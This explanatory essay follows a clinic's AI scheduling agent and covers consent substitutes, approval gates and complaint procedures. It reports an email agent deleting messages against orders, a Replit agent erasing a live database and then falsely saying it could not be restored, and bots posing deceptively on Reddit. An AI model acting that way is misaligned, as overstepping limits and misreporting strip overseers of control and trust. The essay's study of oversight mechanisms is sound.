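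Proxies use one of two standards. Under substituted judgement, the proxy chooses what the patient would have chosen, given the patient's own values. Under best interests, the proxy chooses what would be best for the patient. The two standards usually lead to the same decision, but *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) discusses a case in which they don't. An unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion, but she is a committed Christian Scientist who would have refused it. A proxy who considered only her medical interests would accept the transfusion, while one who used substituted judgement would refuse it.

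Substituted judgement can be unclear. Enoch imagines a second believer who is just as committed but who, faced with death, would have given in and asked for the transfusion. A proxy could follow this believer's convictions or the answer he would have given, and Enoch is not sure which is right.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone making a decision for a person who lacks capacity to act in her best interests and to consider her past and present wishes, feelings and beliefs. People can appoint an attorney for health and welfare decisions while they still have capacity, and a court can appoint a deputy. A husband or daughter does not automatically have the power to decide for her, although the clinic should normally consult them.

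The clinic could proceed as follows:

1. A clinician checks whether the patient can make this particular decision, with help if necessary. Someone who cannot weigh the risks of surgery may still be able to choose between Thursday and Tuesday.
2. The clinic checks who the proxy is and which decisions the proxy's authority covers.
3. The proxy receives the information that the patient would have received.
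4. The clinic records the proxy's decision and reasons, and explains the result to the patient as far as she can follow it.

The main worry is that proxies have preferences of their own. A son who finds Thursdays awkward may sincerely believe that his mother prefers Fridays, and nobody can compare his answer with hers. It helps to ask him why, because the clinic can check a reason like "She has always refused morning appointments" against its records, whereas "She won't mind" gives it little to check.

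### Decisions by a group

If a clinic has to close for a week to replace its wiring, it cannot give each patient a separate answer. A vote gives everyone a say without letting one person block the work. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions citizens' assemblies, a slower and more careful method in which a representative sample of the population discusses a question and recommends a policy.

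Before anyone votes, the organisers need to settle who belongs to the group, what the options are and whether the result is binding. An agent can make polling very easy, but few people may respond. Suppose a clinic polls 400 patients about closing on Thursdays, and 60 reply, 40 of them in favour. Those 40 are 67 percent of the respondents but only 10 percent of the patients polled.

A vote also overrides the minority. Levine, Franklin and colleagues imagine a New Year's Eve party in a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours had agreed to a late night, police who knew this would have good reason to let the party continue. But if only nineteen of twenty had agreed, the last one would still have a claim to quiet.

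A group can therefore settle matters on which no member has a separate claim, such as which week the clinic closes. Even then, the clinic should reduce the losses of those who were outvoted where it can, perhaps by sending a nurse to those who cannot wait, and give them a realistic chance of a better result next time. If the majority always chooses Thursday for training, patients who can come only on Thursdays will lose every time, whereas rotating the day would spread the burden.

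Consultation gives people less power than a vote, because the organisation listens to them but still makes the decision. It can be the only option when nobody knows yet who will be affected.

### Review by a committee

In the United States, medical researchers who want to study people without their consent need permission from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects. The review is meant to let people with no stake in the results check whether the researchers need to go ahead without asking. The rules are a useful model for an agent's actions because they break the decision into separate findings.

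One set of rules is in section 46.116 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* lists four long-standing criteria, and Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) includes a newer one about identifiable information. The IRB must find that the study meets all of them. Suppose the clinic applied them to a patient whose routine check it wants to move but whom it cannot reach:

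- The research involves no more than minimal risk. A two-week delay to a routine check would probably qualify, but a delay to a pre-operative assessment would not.
- The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver. The clinic would fail this test if only one or two patients were out of reach, because it could simply see them on Thursday morning. It might pass if there were fifteen.
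- If the study uses identifiable information or specimens, it could not practicably use anonymous ones. The agent needs the patient's name and phone number to move her appointment, but it probably does not need her diagnosis.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. This would rule out using a patient's portal password without her permission, even if the intrusion carried no risk.
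- Where appropriate, subjects receive more information afterwards. Northeastern University explains that this criterion is meant to require researchers to debrief people they have deceived. The clinic would tell the patient what it had done and why.

Emergency research needs different rules because the risks can be far from minimal. A trial of a new treatment for cardiac arrest, for example, cannot wait for the patient to wake up and consent. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* notes that the two sets of regulations appear to conflict, because the set in Title 45 allows consent to be waived only for minimal-risk research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created what it called a "narrow exception" for emergencies in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996).

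eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives the current text, section 50.24 of Title 21. The IRB needs the agreement of a licensed physician who is not otherwise involved in the trial, and it must find and document that the trial meets seven conditions:

1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research is necessary to find out what works.
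2. Consent is not feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment must start before anyone could get permission from their representatives, and researchers cannot identify likely patients in advance.
3. Taking part could directly benefit the patients. Earlier studies support this, and the risks are reasonable given the patients' condition and the standard treatment.
4. The researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the waiver.
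5. The researchers have worked out how long they have to start treatment. They commit to trying to contact each patient's representative within that time and, if feasible, asking for consent.
6. The IRB has approved a consent procedure for cases where asking is feasible, and a procedure for family members to object.
7. The patients have extra protection. Researchers consult representatives of the community, publish the plans and risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. If they cannot reach a representative in time, they try to ask another family member whether he or she objects.

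Researchers must tell the patient, or someone close to her, about the trial as soon as feasible and explain that she can leave it without penalty. If they tell a relative first and the patient then recovers, they must tell her too.

The clinic's training day would not meet these conditions, because no patient's life depends on it and it doesn't directly benefit the people whose appointments move. But parts of the rule would be useful for agents. Researchers have to keep trying to ask for consent while there is time. A relative who has no authority to consent can still object, so objecting requires less authority than consenting.

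The rule also makes it harder to shop around for a lenient IRB. An IRB that refuses a trial under this exception must give its reasons in writing. The trial's sponsor must pass them on to the FDA and to other IRBs that have been asked to review the same or a substantially equivalent trial. An agent's approval software could similarly show each new approver any earlier refusal of the same plan.

### The Zurich experiment

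A committee can identify the right problems and still fail to protect anyone. In April 2025, it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly tested AI-generated arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

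The researchers used another AI system to read the posting histories of the people the bots replied to and infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The users, the forum's moderators and Reddit did not know about the experiment beforehand. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI.

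The ethics committee that reviewed the project considered it "exceptionally challenging", a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The researchers informed none of the users, and the bots broke the forum's rules.

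The university initially stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said the benefits outweighed the risks. That might be a reason to run a study, but it does not explain why the users had no choice about taking part.

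The instructions to the profiling model also included a false claim that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and, on that basis, an assurance that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. Like the clinic manager's message that every patient knew about the change, this claim came from someone who wanted the AI to continue.

The study would have had trouble meeting the US criteria for a waiver of informed consent. Posing as a trauma counsellor in a real discussion is hard to describe as minimal risk. The researchers could also have recruited volunteers who knew that some of their opponents might be AI, although that knowledge might have changed how people argued. A committee applying the practicability criterion seriously would have had to decide whether that difference justified the secrecy.

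Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. An organisation that uses agents could go further and enforce a committee's conditions in software. For example, if a committee allows a message only after the forum's moderators agree, the agent should be unable to post until someone has recorded their agreement.

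### What people would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is the claim that affected people would agree if asked under stated conditions. It is central to contractualism, a family of moral theories that judge actions by what the affected people could agree to. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an action is permissible if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Applying Scanlon's test means comparing the burden a principle would place on each person with what others would lose without it. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) requires the reasons in this comparison to be personal, individual and generic. Personal reasons concern how the principle affects someone's own life. Individual reasons do not add up across people, so small conveniences for thirty staff members cannot together outweigh one patient's lost operation.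 Generic reasons are those that anyone in the same position would typically have.

Patients could reasonably reject a principle that let a clinic move a pre-operative assessment without reaching the patient whenever this made training easier. They would find it harder to reject one that allowed the move only when the building was unsafe, and only if the clinic protected the operation date and kept trying to contact the patient.

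Scanlon's test does not predict what a particular patient would say, since she might refuse for a bad reason. Virtual bargaining, which comes closer to a prediction, involves imagining the negotiation that the affected people would have had and acting on the likely result. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use this kind of reasoning to decide when breaking a rule is acceptable.

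In the first study, 360 participants read about Hank, whom a rich stranger offers money to damage his neighbour's property. The damage ranged from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and the offer from $100 to $1 million. In one version, the stranger threatened Hank's son instead. A separate group of 100 people estimated how much money an owner would want for each kind of damage. The main findings across the studies were:

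- Participants were more willing to let Hank accept when the offer was larger or the damage was smaller, as they would be if they were imagining a bargain. However, 59.7 percent rejected every case they saw.
- Many thought Hank should give the neighbour half the money. Others chose an amount close to the cost of the damage.
- In the second study, Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger called Steve, whom he could not contact in time. Of 163 participants, 42.3 percent said he should do it and pay Steve, while 41.7 percent said he should refuse. Only 1.8 percent wanted him to give the money to charity, which suggests that few were simply trying to do the most good.
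- In the third study, which had 727 participants including a replication, people were more likely to favour painting the house and sharing the money if the neighbour was reasonable than if he was unreasonable and very protective of his house.

These experiments show how people make moral judgements, not whether those judgements are correct. They also give an agent a reason for caution, because even with $1 million available to share with Steve, about four in ten participants thought Hank should leave the house alone. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues warn that people may rig an imagined bargain in their own favour, as in "I bet my neighbor wants bleach spilled on his lawn!" The researchers also suspect that imagining a bargain works only for small groups unless people use shortcuts.

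### Virtual bargaining by an AI agent

Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that AI systems deliberately use shortcuts to approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. They call this approach resource-rational contractualism. Under it, an agent should choose a method that suits the stakes. It could follow an existing rule in ordinary cases, simulate a negotiation in unusual ones, and bring real people together when a new situation needs a definite agreement.

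They offer one way to score a possible arrangement *x*, based on the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. The agent multiplies the gains of all *N* affected people:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Each Δ*uᵢ*(*x*) is how much better off a person would be with the arrangement than without it. The agent chooses the method with the highest expected score after subtracting the cost of using it. If gains are measured in pounds, an evening appointment that gained the clinic £20 and the patient £5 would score 100, while one that gained them £12 and £13 would score 156. The total gain is £25 in both cases, but the more equal split scores higher because the gains are multiplied.

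The agent must first exclude arrangements that leave anyone worse off. If the clinic gains £30 and two patients each lose £10, the product is 30 × (−10) × (−10) = 3,000, because the two minus signs cancel. Nash's bargainers would never reach this arrangement, since either patient could refuse it.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested their idea on four models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. One case asks whether an agent may open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can contact. When told to follow rules, the models did well on the easy cases but poorly on these hard ones. When told to simulate a bargain, they were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. Letting them choose a method gave results in between.

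The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using an ideal bargain as the standard. Their experiment therefore shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning when told to, but not whether real collaborators would want an agent to open their files.

### Dworkin's objection and Enoch's reply

John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Consent changes what others may do because someone actually gives it. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions.

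Another objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for an act. Suppose a doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient because the patient would consent, and the patient would consent because she wants to live. Then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

Enoch replies that this overlooks cases like that of the unconscious Christian Scientist. The doctor may think her religious reasons for refusing treatment are bad. Even so, the fact that she would refuse gives him a separate reason to hold back, because doing so respects her autonomy.

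Enoch distinguishes two things autonomy can involve. Non-alienation means that a person's life fits her own deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can help protect it. Sovereignty means that she has the final say. If Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter refuses to pass it for the sake of his health, she does not threaten his deepest values, but she overrides a decision that belongs to him, whatever he would have decided under other conditions.

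Dworkin and Enoch therefore seem to be right about different cases. Hypothetical consent can guide a decision about someone who is unconscious, but it cannot replace the answer of someone who could have been asked. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. The collaborator with the protected file might feel the same way, and an agent could wrong her by not asking even if it predicted her answer correctly.

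### Checking an agent's guess

The clinic can test the agent's predictions by having it write them down before the nurse phones anyone, then comparing them with the patients' answers. This is a fair test of the agent's overall accuracy, but high accuracy doesn't show that the agent can predict who will refuse. If 95 percent of patients agree to a move, an agent that always predicts "yes" will be right 95 percent of the time without predicting a single refusal. The clinic should therefore check how many of the refusals the agent predicted. With 40 patients, however, it would expect only two refusals, which is too few to judge how well the agent predicts them.

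A perfect record may also be weak evidence if it is short. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that 20 patients will agree. An agent that was wrong 14 percent of the time would still get 20 in a row right about once in twenty attempts. For a pre-operative assessment, the clinic in the earlier example wanted to be just over 99 percent sure that the patient agreed. By the same standard, the agent would need about 310 correct predictions in a row to support that level of confidence.

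The people the clinic can reach may also differ from those it cannot. A patient who does not answer may be travelling or already in hospital, and either could change what she would accept. The clinic could ask her afterwards whether she would have agreed, but knowing how the change turned out could affect her answer.

For small matters, such as which of two similar times to offer first, a record of good predictions is probably enough. If an action could cause someone to lose her operation, the agent should show what it knows about that particular person and let a human decide whether the matter can wait.

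### The two patients on Wednesday evening

The surgical patient can make her own decisions, so no one else has the right to make this one just because she can't be reached. Her husband is her emergency contact but not her proxy. The nurse can ask him to have her call the clinic, without mentioning the assessment.

Her assessment can stay on Thursday, so the clinic does not need to guess whether she would accept Friday. The agent might predict that she would, since the other two surgical patients did.

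If a burst pipe closed the building overnight, the clinic would have to cancel the patient's assessment without asking her, and it could use hypothetical consent only to choose the new date. It would hold Friday at nine for her rather than a slot the following week, so that her operation could still go ahead. The nurse would keep phoning her, and she could still ask for a different time.

A nurse who knows the man with dementia phones him and explains the two possible dates, but he cannot remember them long enough to compare them. His daughter is his attorney for health and welfare decisions, and the clinic checks the document appointing her before asking her.

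The daughter says her father always hated making a fuss and would have told the clinic to do whatever suited it. Substituted judgement therefore favours the move. But changes of routine now frighten him, and he has been expecting Thursday all week, so his present interests favour keeping Thursday. She chooses Thursday. This also suits her, since she has already taken the day off, but the nurse has seen how he reacts to changes and can confirm that they frighten him.

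The agent leaves his follow-up on Thursday morning, which the notice already allows for anyone who objects. That leaves 35 patients covered by the notice. The four substitutes compare as follows:

| Substitute | Speed | Whom it covers | Evidence required | What the clinic still owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy consent | Minutes if the proxy is known and available, otherwise days | One person who cannot make this decision | The person's lack of capacity, the proxy's authority, and reasons based on the person's wishes or interests | An explanation she can follow, and her own choice if she regains capacity |
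| Collective decision | Days to months | A whole group, but not claims that belong to individual members | Who belongs to the group, how many took part, and what they knew | Reasons and practical help for the outvoted, and a chance to reopen the decision |
| Committee review | Usually weeks, unless the committee has approved a rule in advance | People in a defined situation, including those nobody can identify yet | A documented finding on each criterion, including attempts to ask | Prompt notice, a way to withdraw where possible, and proof that the clinic met the committee's conditions |
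| Hypothetical consent | Seconds | Anyone whose wishes the agent can estimate, but only as a guide | Facts about this person's own commitments, and a record of tested predictions | Notice, a chance to give her real answer, and reversal or repair if she objects |

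## Carrying out the approved action and hearing objections

By six o'clock on Wednesday evening, the clinic has decided what to do with each of the forty appointments. Thirty-five will move unless the patient objects, two pre-operative assessments will move to Friday with the patients' agreement, and three appointments will stay on Thursday morning. The manager approves this list. Patients can object until the clinic opens at half past eight on Thursday, so most of the changes will happen more than fourteen hours after her approval.

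A patient may reply in that time, or a laboratory may send a worrying test result. The agent may also find what looks like a better timetable. The clinic needs to make sure the agent carries out only what the manager approved, and only if the facts she based her approval on are still true.

### Why telling the agent to wait is not enough

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue ordering it to stop by instant message. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

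Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Her real inbox was too large for the safeguards she had tested. According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure happened during "compaction", when the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. An early instruction can drop out of the shortened version.

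Both of Yue's safeguards, the rule about waiting and the later orders to stop, relied on the model reading a message and following it. A more reliable design puts the check in a separate program, or gate, that holds the password to the mailbox or booking system. The model can propose a deletion, but the gate blocks it unless there is a valid approval, even if the model no longer has the rule in its context. A stop button should also work through the gate, by cutting off the agent's access.

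UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* draw the same lesson from an incident in July 2025. A user of Replit, a service for building software with AI, had repeatedly told its agent not to change any code. The agent had a password that worked on both the test system and the live one, and it erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

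An approval gate can enforce only the conditions it can check. Before the agent moves a surgical patient's assessment, the gate can require a record that she agreed, but it cannot check whether she understood the question.

### Tying the approval to one action

Online payments show how to limit an approval to a particular action. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who authorises an online payment generates a code that works only for the amount and payee she agreed to. If she approves €80 for a plumber and someone changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid. The bank must show her both details and may accept the code only once. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* contains a matching rule for the United Kingdom.

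An agent's approval can work in a similar way. The UT Austin slides recommend writing out the exact action and calculating a digital fingerprint of it, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Let H(*a*) be the fingerprint of the action *a* that the manager approved, and *T* the time when her approval expires. At time *t*, the gate allows the agent to take action *b* only if

H(*b*) = H(*a*) and *t* < *T*

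The gate also checks that nobody has already used the approval and that the facts it was based on are still true. If any check fails, the agent has to stop and prepare a new request.

The clinic's approval needs to tie each patient to a particular slot. If it listed only the patients and the new slots, the agent could exchange two patients' times, and one of them might then wait longer than the doctor allowed. The European rule for batches of payments has a similar weakness. It requires the code for a batch to match the total amount and the specified payees, but does not mention the amount for each payee. As written, it would not invalidate the code if someone swapped the amounts of a €100 payment to one person and a €300 payment to another.

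The right expiry time depends on the task. In the slides, an approval lasts 15 minutes, which suits an action that happens immediately. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who passes a face scan and approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address. A short time limit would not catch this, but a fingerprint of the approved order would. The clinic's approval has to last overnight, so it expires at nine on Thursday morning and relies on the other checks until then.

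### Signed mandates for shopping agents

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies these ideas to agents that shop. It describes the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses two signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and signs for it. If not, she signs a set of limits in advance, such as "two tickets, at most £120". The agent then chooses a purchase and signs for it with its own key, and the companies involved check that it fits her limits. AP2 requires ordinary software, not a language model, to make these checks. The user has to sign on a screen that no language model controls. Permission given in advance should expire as soon as the task allows, and the agent may not use it to attempt another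 purchase unless the first attempt was rejected.

These rules mainly protect the people who are paying and being paid. UCP (2026), the specification of a shopping protocol that can use AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting "business" and the payment mandate as protecting "funds". All five of AP2's roles belong to the sale. Suppose a man has his agent pay to move his family's flights a day earlier. The mandates can prove that he accepted the price, but they contain nothing from his sister, who now has to leave early too. European payment codes would not protect her either.

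The clinic has to add this protection itself. Each line of its approved list should link to evidence about the patient as well as the manager, such as the record of a delivered notice or a surgical patient's exact words agreeing to Friday.

### From Wednesday evening to Thursday morning

Shortly after six on Wednesday, the agent moves the two assessments to Friday, because both patients have agreed. It first confirms that the hospital has not changed their operation dates. The other 35 patients keep their Thursday slots overnight, and the agent also holds their new ones. Other people can't book those 35 later slots that night, but any patient can refuse the change without losing anything.

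By half past eight, one patient has objected, staff have not reached a second whose text failed, and the laboratory has reported an abnormal result for a third. All three should stay on Thursday. If the approval had a single fingerprint for the whole list, removing these patients would invalidate it, and the manager would have to approve the whole list again just as the training started.

The clinic avoids this by giving each line its own fingerprint. The manager's approval allows up to five lines to drop out, but the agent may not change or add any. If six patients drop out, the agent has to ask her again, because the clinic might need more staff. If she does not answer, the appointments stay where they are.

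The agent then carries out the remaining 32 moves in stages:

1. It moves five patients, picked at random.
2. The gate compares the result with the booking system's own records.
3. If the five are correct, the agent moves the other 27.
4. It texts each patient only after the gate has confirmed the new booking, because nobody can recall a text.

A fault that affects every move would show up in the first five. If a fault affected only 8 of the 32 moves, the first five would include at least one faulty move about 79 percent of the time.

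The clinic can no longer undo every change, because the training has begun. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends deciding before an agent acts whether someone could reverse, pause or compensate for each type of action. The harder an action is to repair, the stronger the checks beforehand should be. The clinic keeps four appointments free the following week for patients who turn out to have a problem with the change.

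Finally, the gate records what changed, which approval it relied on and what each patient had been told. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais warns against labelling an action "human-approved" when it went ahead under an earlier delegation. For these moves, an accurate entry would be "Manager approved at 18:02 on Wednesday; notice delivered; no objection found by 08:30". An entry that said "Patient agreed" would be false. The clinic should also limit who can read the records, since they contain medical information.

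### What agent developers publish about challenges

*When Agents Act Unwatched* looked for safeguards of this kind in 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The audit counted a checkpoint only if it came before the consequence, and it did not count simply retrying a failed task as recovery.

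| What the audit looked for | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
| A record of its actions | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 |
| A checkpoint before the consequence | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to recover from a wrong action | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Only one document described a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a working agent. Many others mentioned feedback or human review without explaining who would respond or what they could correct.

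One researcher did the coding, and the paper reports no independent check of those judgements. The audit also covered only public documents, chosen because they were technically detailed. Companies may have complaints procedures that they describe elsewhere or keep internal. The counts therefore do not show how often agents in use lack these safeguards. But an affected person can make little use of an unpublished procedure unless someone tells her about it.

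### What a person needs in order to object

A patient who never used the agent cannot open its log or read the manager's instruction. To challenge what it did, she needs five things from the clinic:

- Notice that the action happened, in words she can understand. Without it, she may blame herself for misremembering the appointment.
- An identifier, such as "change T-117", so that staff can find the right record without her having to explain how the agent works.
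- The name of the person or office responsible. Agency law encourages human agents to disclose whom they work for so that liability falls on the right party, as Riedl and Desai explain.
- A deadline that leaves time to discover the problem. The clinic must keep its records at least that long, and should also say when it will reply.
- A remedy. The person who hears the objection must be able to change the appointment or pay compensation, or the patient can only complain.

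The notice could fit in a text:

> Your Thursday appointment has moved to next Wednesday at 10:10. The clinic's AI agent made this change and our practice manager approved it. If it causes a problem, you can reply, call or visit us within 28 days, quoting T-117. Someone who did not plan the change will answer within three working days. We can look for an earlier time and pay for a wasted journey.

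Patients who share a phone would get a shorter message asking them to call. The clinic should also accept objections in person and in other languages, because a patient who struggled with the first text may struggle with an online form too.

Few people may object even when a lot has gone wrong. If patients objected at the 5 percent rate that Cigna expected for appeals, a clinic that harmed 20 patients would hear from one of them. The clinic should therefore phone a few patients who have not complained and ask how the change affected them.

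### Who answers for the agent

An organisation may be tempted to blame its software. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, calls this "accountability laundering".

Agency law gives little support to that excuse. According to Dalton Powell, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as mere instruments of the person using them. The Restatement is not binding, but courts often rely on it. A human agent who overspends may have to pay the difference, but a program cannot, so someone else has to bear the loss.

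In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada rejected the airline's attempt to treat its chatbot as separate from the company. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of getting a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets on that basis, but Air Canada refused a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

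Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

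This was a small-claims decision about inaccurate information, so it does not settle who is liable when an agent acts. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The clinic has a similar relationship with its patients, but a stranger who loses a slot might struggle to show that the clinic owed them a duty of care.

It also helped that Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada employee admitted three days after receiving the screenshot that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt had to wait another year for an order for payment. A patient whose appointment an agent has moved may have no conversation to screenshot, which is another reason for the clinic to give her an identifier.

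### Rights to human review

Some laws already let people ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If a contract or a person's explicit consent permits such a decision, that person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. British data protection law has comparable safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

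These rights would probably not help most of the clinic's patients, because a delayed routine check may not be significant enough and a doctor and a manager took part in the decision. Human approval can therefore weaken a person's right to human review, even if the approver never considered her circumstances. How much it weakens that right depends on whether the approver was meaningfully involved. If a manager clicked "approve" without reading the list, that approval would be a poor reason to deny a patient a review.

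The clinic can avoid arguing about this by offering a review to anyone the agent affects.

### A patient's complaint

On Friday, a patient complains about change T-117. She left work early on Thursday for a blood pressure check booked for two o'clock, losing £40 in wages, and found the clinic closed for training. She says she had refused the new time.

The clinic gives the complaint to a nurse who had no part in the plan. In its record for T-117, the agent reports that the notice arrived on Wednesday and that it found no objection by half past eight. The UT Austin slides are right that an agent's own report is not evidence of what happened, so the nurse also searches the messaging service. She finds a reply from an unknown number: "Sorry, can't do that day. Please keep Thursday."

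The patient's phone had run out of credit, so she had replied from her daughter's phone. The agent could not match the number to a patient and filed the message as "unmatched". The next morning she left her own phone in a locker at work and missed the confirmation. The clinic had promised to honour any objection that arrived before opening time. Her objection arrived in time, so the nurse upholds the complaint.

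The patient accepts one of the four appointments the clinic had kept free. The clinic apologises, pays her £40 and her bus fare, and corrects the record to show that she objected. The clinic can try to recover the money from the messaging company if that company caused the fault, but the patient does not have to work out which company to blame.

The nurse also searches for other unmatched replies from that night and finds one, from a patient who was happy with the new time. From now on, the gate will hold every move that depends on a patient's silence until someone has read any unmatched replies.

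The nurse sends the patient a written explanation with the name of an outside reviewer, in case the patient disagrees with the outcome. A reviewer inside the clinic might simply uphold the first decision, as happened at Cigna.

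## Testing whether an approval meant anything

The nurse who upheld the complaint found a fault in how the agent handled replies. She did not check whether the manager's approval had meant anything, and one complaint would not have been enough to judge that. Suppose the clinic asks an auditor to check after a year, when the agent has made 1,000 requests and the manager has approved 930.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

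Assume that 100 of the 1,000 requests deserved refusal, although the auditor does not know this yet. A careful manager might have refused 70 of those and nothing else. A manager who refused 7 percent of requests at random would have the same approval rate, with these results on average:

| | Careful manager | Random manager |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 | 930 |
| Bad requests refused | 70 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
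| Good requests refused | 0 of 900 | 63 of 900 |

Programmers' 93 percent approval rate in Claude Code could therefore come from either kind of approver. The auditor needs to compare the share of bad requests that the manager refuses with the share of good requests that the manager refuses. The two shares are equal for a manager who decides at random or refuses everything, so the gap between them is zero. The careful manager's gap is 70 percentage points.

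The easiest way for the auditor to start is by reading some of the refusals. Only about one in ten of the random manager's refusals would be justified, so if the auditor reads ten and finds all ten justified, the manager is almost certainly not refusing at random. The manager could still be refusing only the most blatant cases, so the auditor also has to read some approvals. In a sample of 100 approvals, about 3 of the careful manager's would be wrong, compared with 10 of the random manager's.

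Whoever reads these files should decide what the right answer was before finding out what happened to the patient. Otherwise a reasonable approval that turned out badly will look careless. The clinic should also avoid setting a target for refusals, because a manager who has to refuse 10 percent of requests can do so without reading any of them.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the clinic places a request that it knows deserves refusal among the real ones and sees whether the manager catches it. The auditor then doesn't have to work out the right answer afterwards. At the clinic, it could work like this:

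1. A doctor and a patient representative write the test requests and record why each deserves refusal. Some break the manager's own rules. Others follow her instructions exactly but would wrong a patient.
2. The agent's software presents them on the usual screen, with invented patients. The gate blocks the action whatever the manager answers.
3. The manager learns that it was a test as soon as she has decided, so that she doesn't plan staffing around patients who do not exist.

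She should know from the start that the clinic runs such tests, but not when.

A perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds. If the manager misses a share *m* of bad requests, she catches *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 10 percent, she would still catch all 30 of 30 about 4 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of *m* at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

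*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Result | Miss rate that remains possible, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 caught of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 caught of 30 | Up to about 10% |
| 29 caught of 30 | Up to 15% |
| 59 caught of 59 | Up to 5% |
| 299 caught of 299 | Up to 1% |

The manager receives about 20 requests a week. If the clinic adds two tests a week, 30 tests take 15 weeks and 299 take nearly three years. A small organisation can therefore find out that an approver is bad much sooner than it can show that she is excellent. Pooling results from several approvers gives a more precise average but doesn't show how each one performs. Anthropic's experiment included one dangerous command for each of its 1,053 paid testers, which is enough to estimate how the group performs but not to tell whether a particular tester is reliable.

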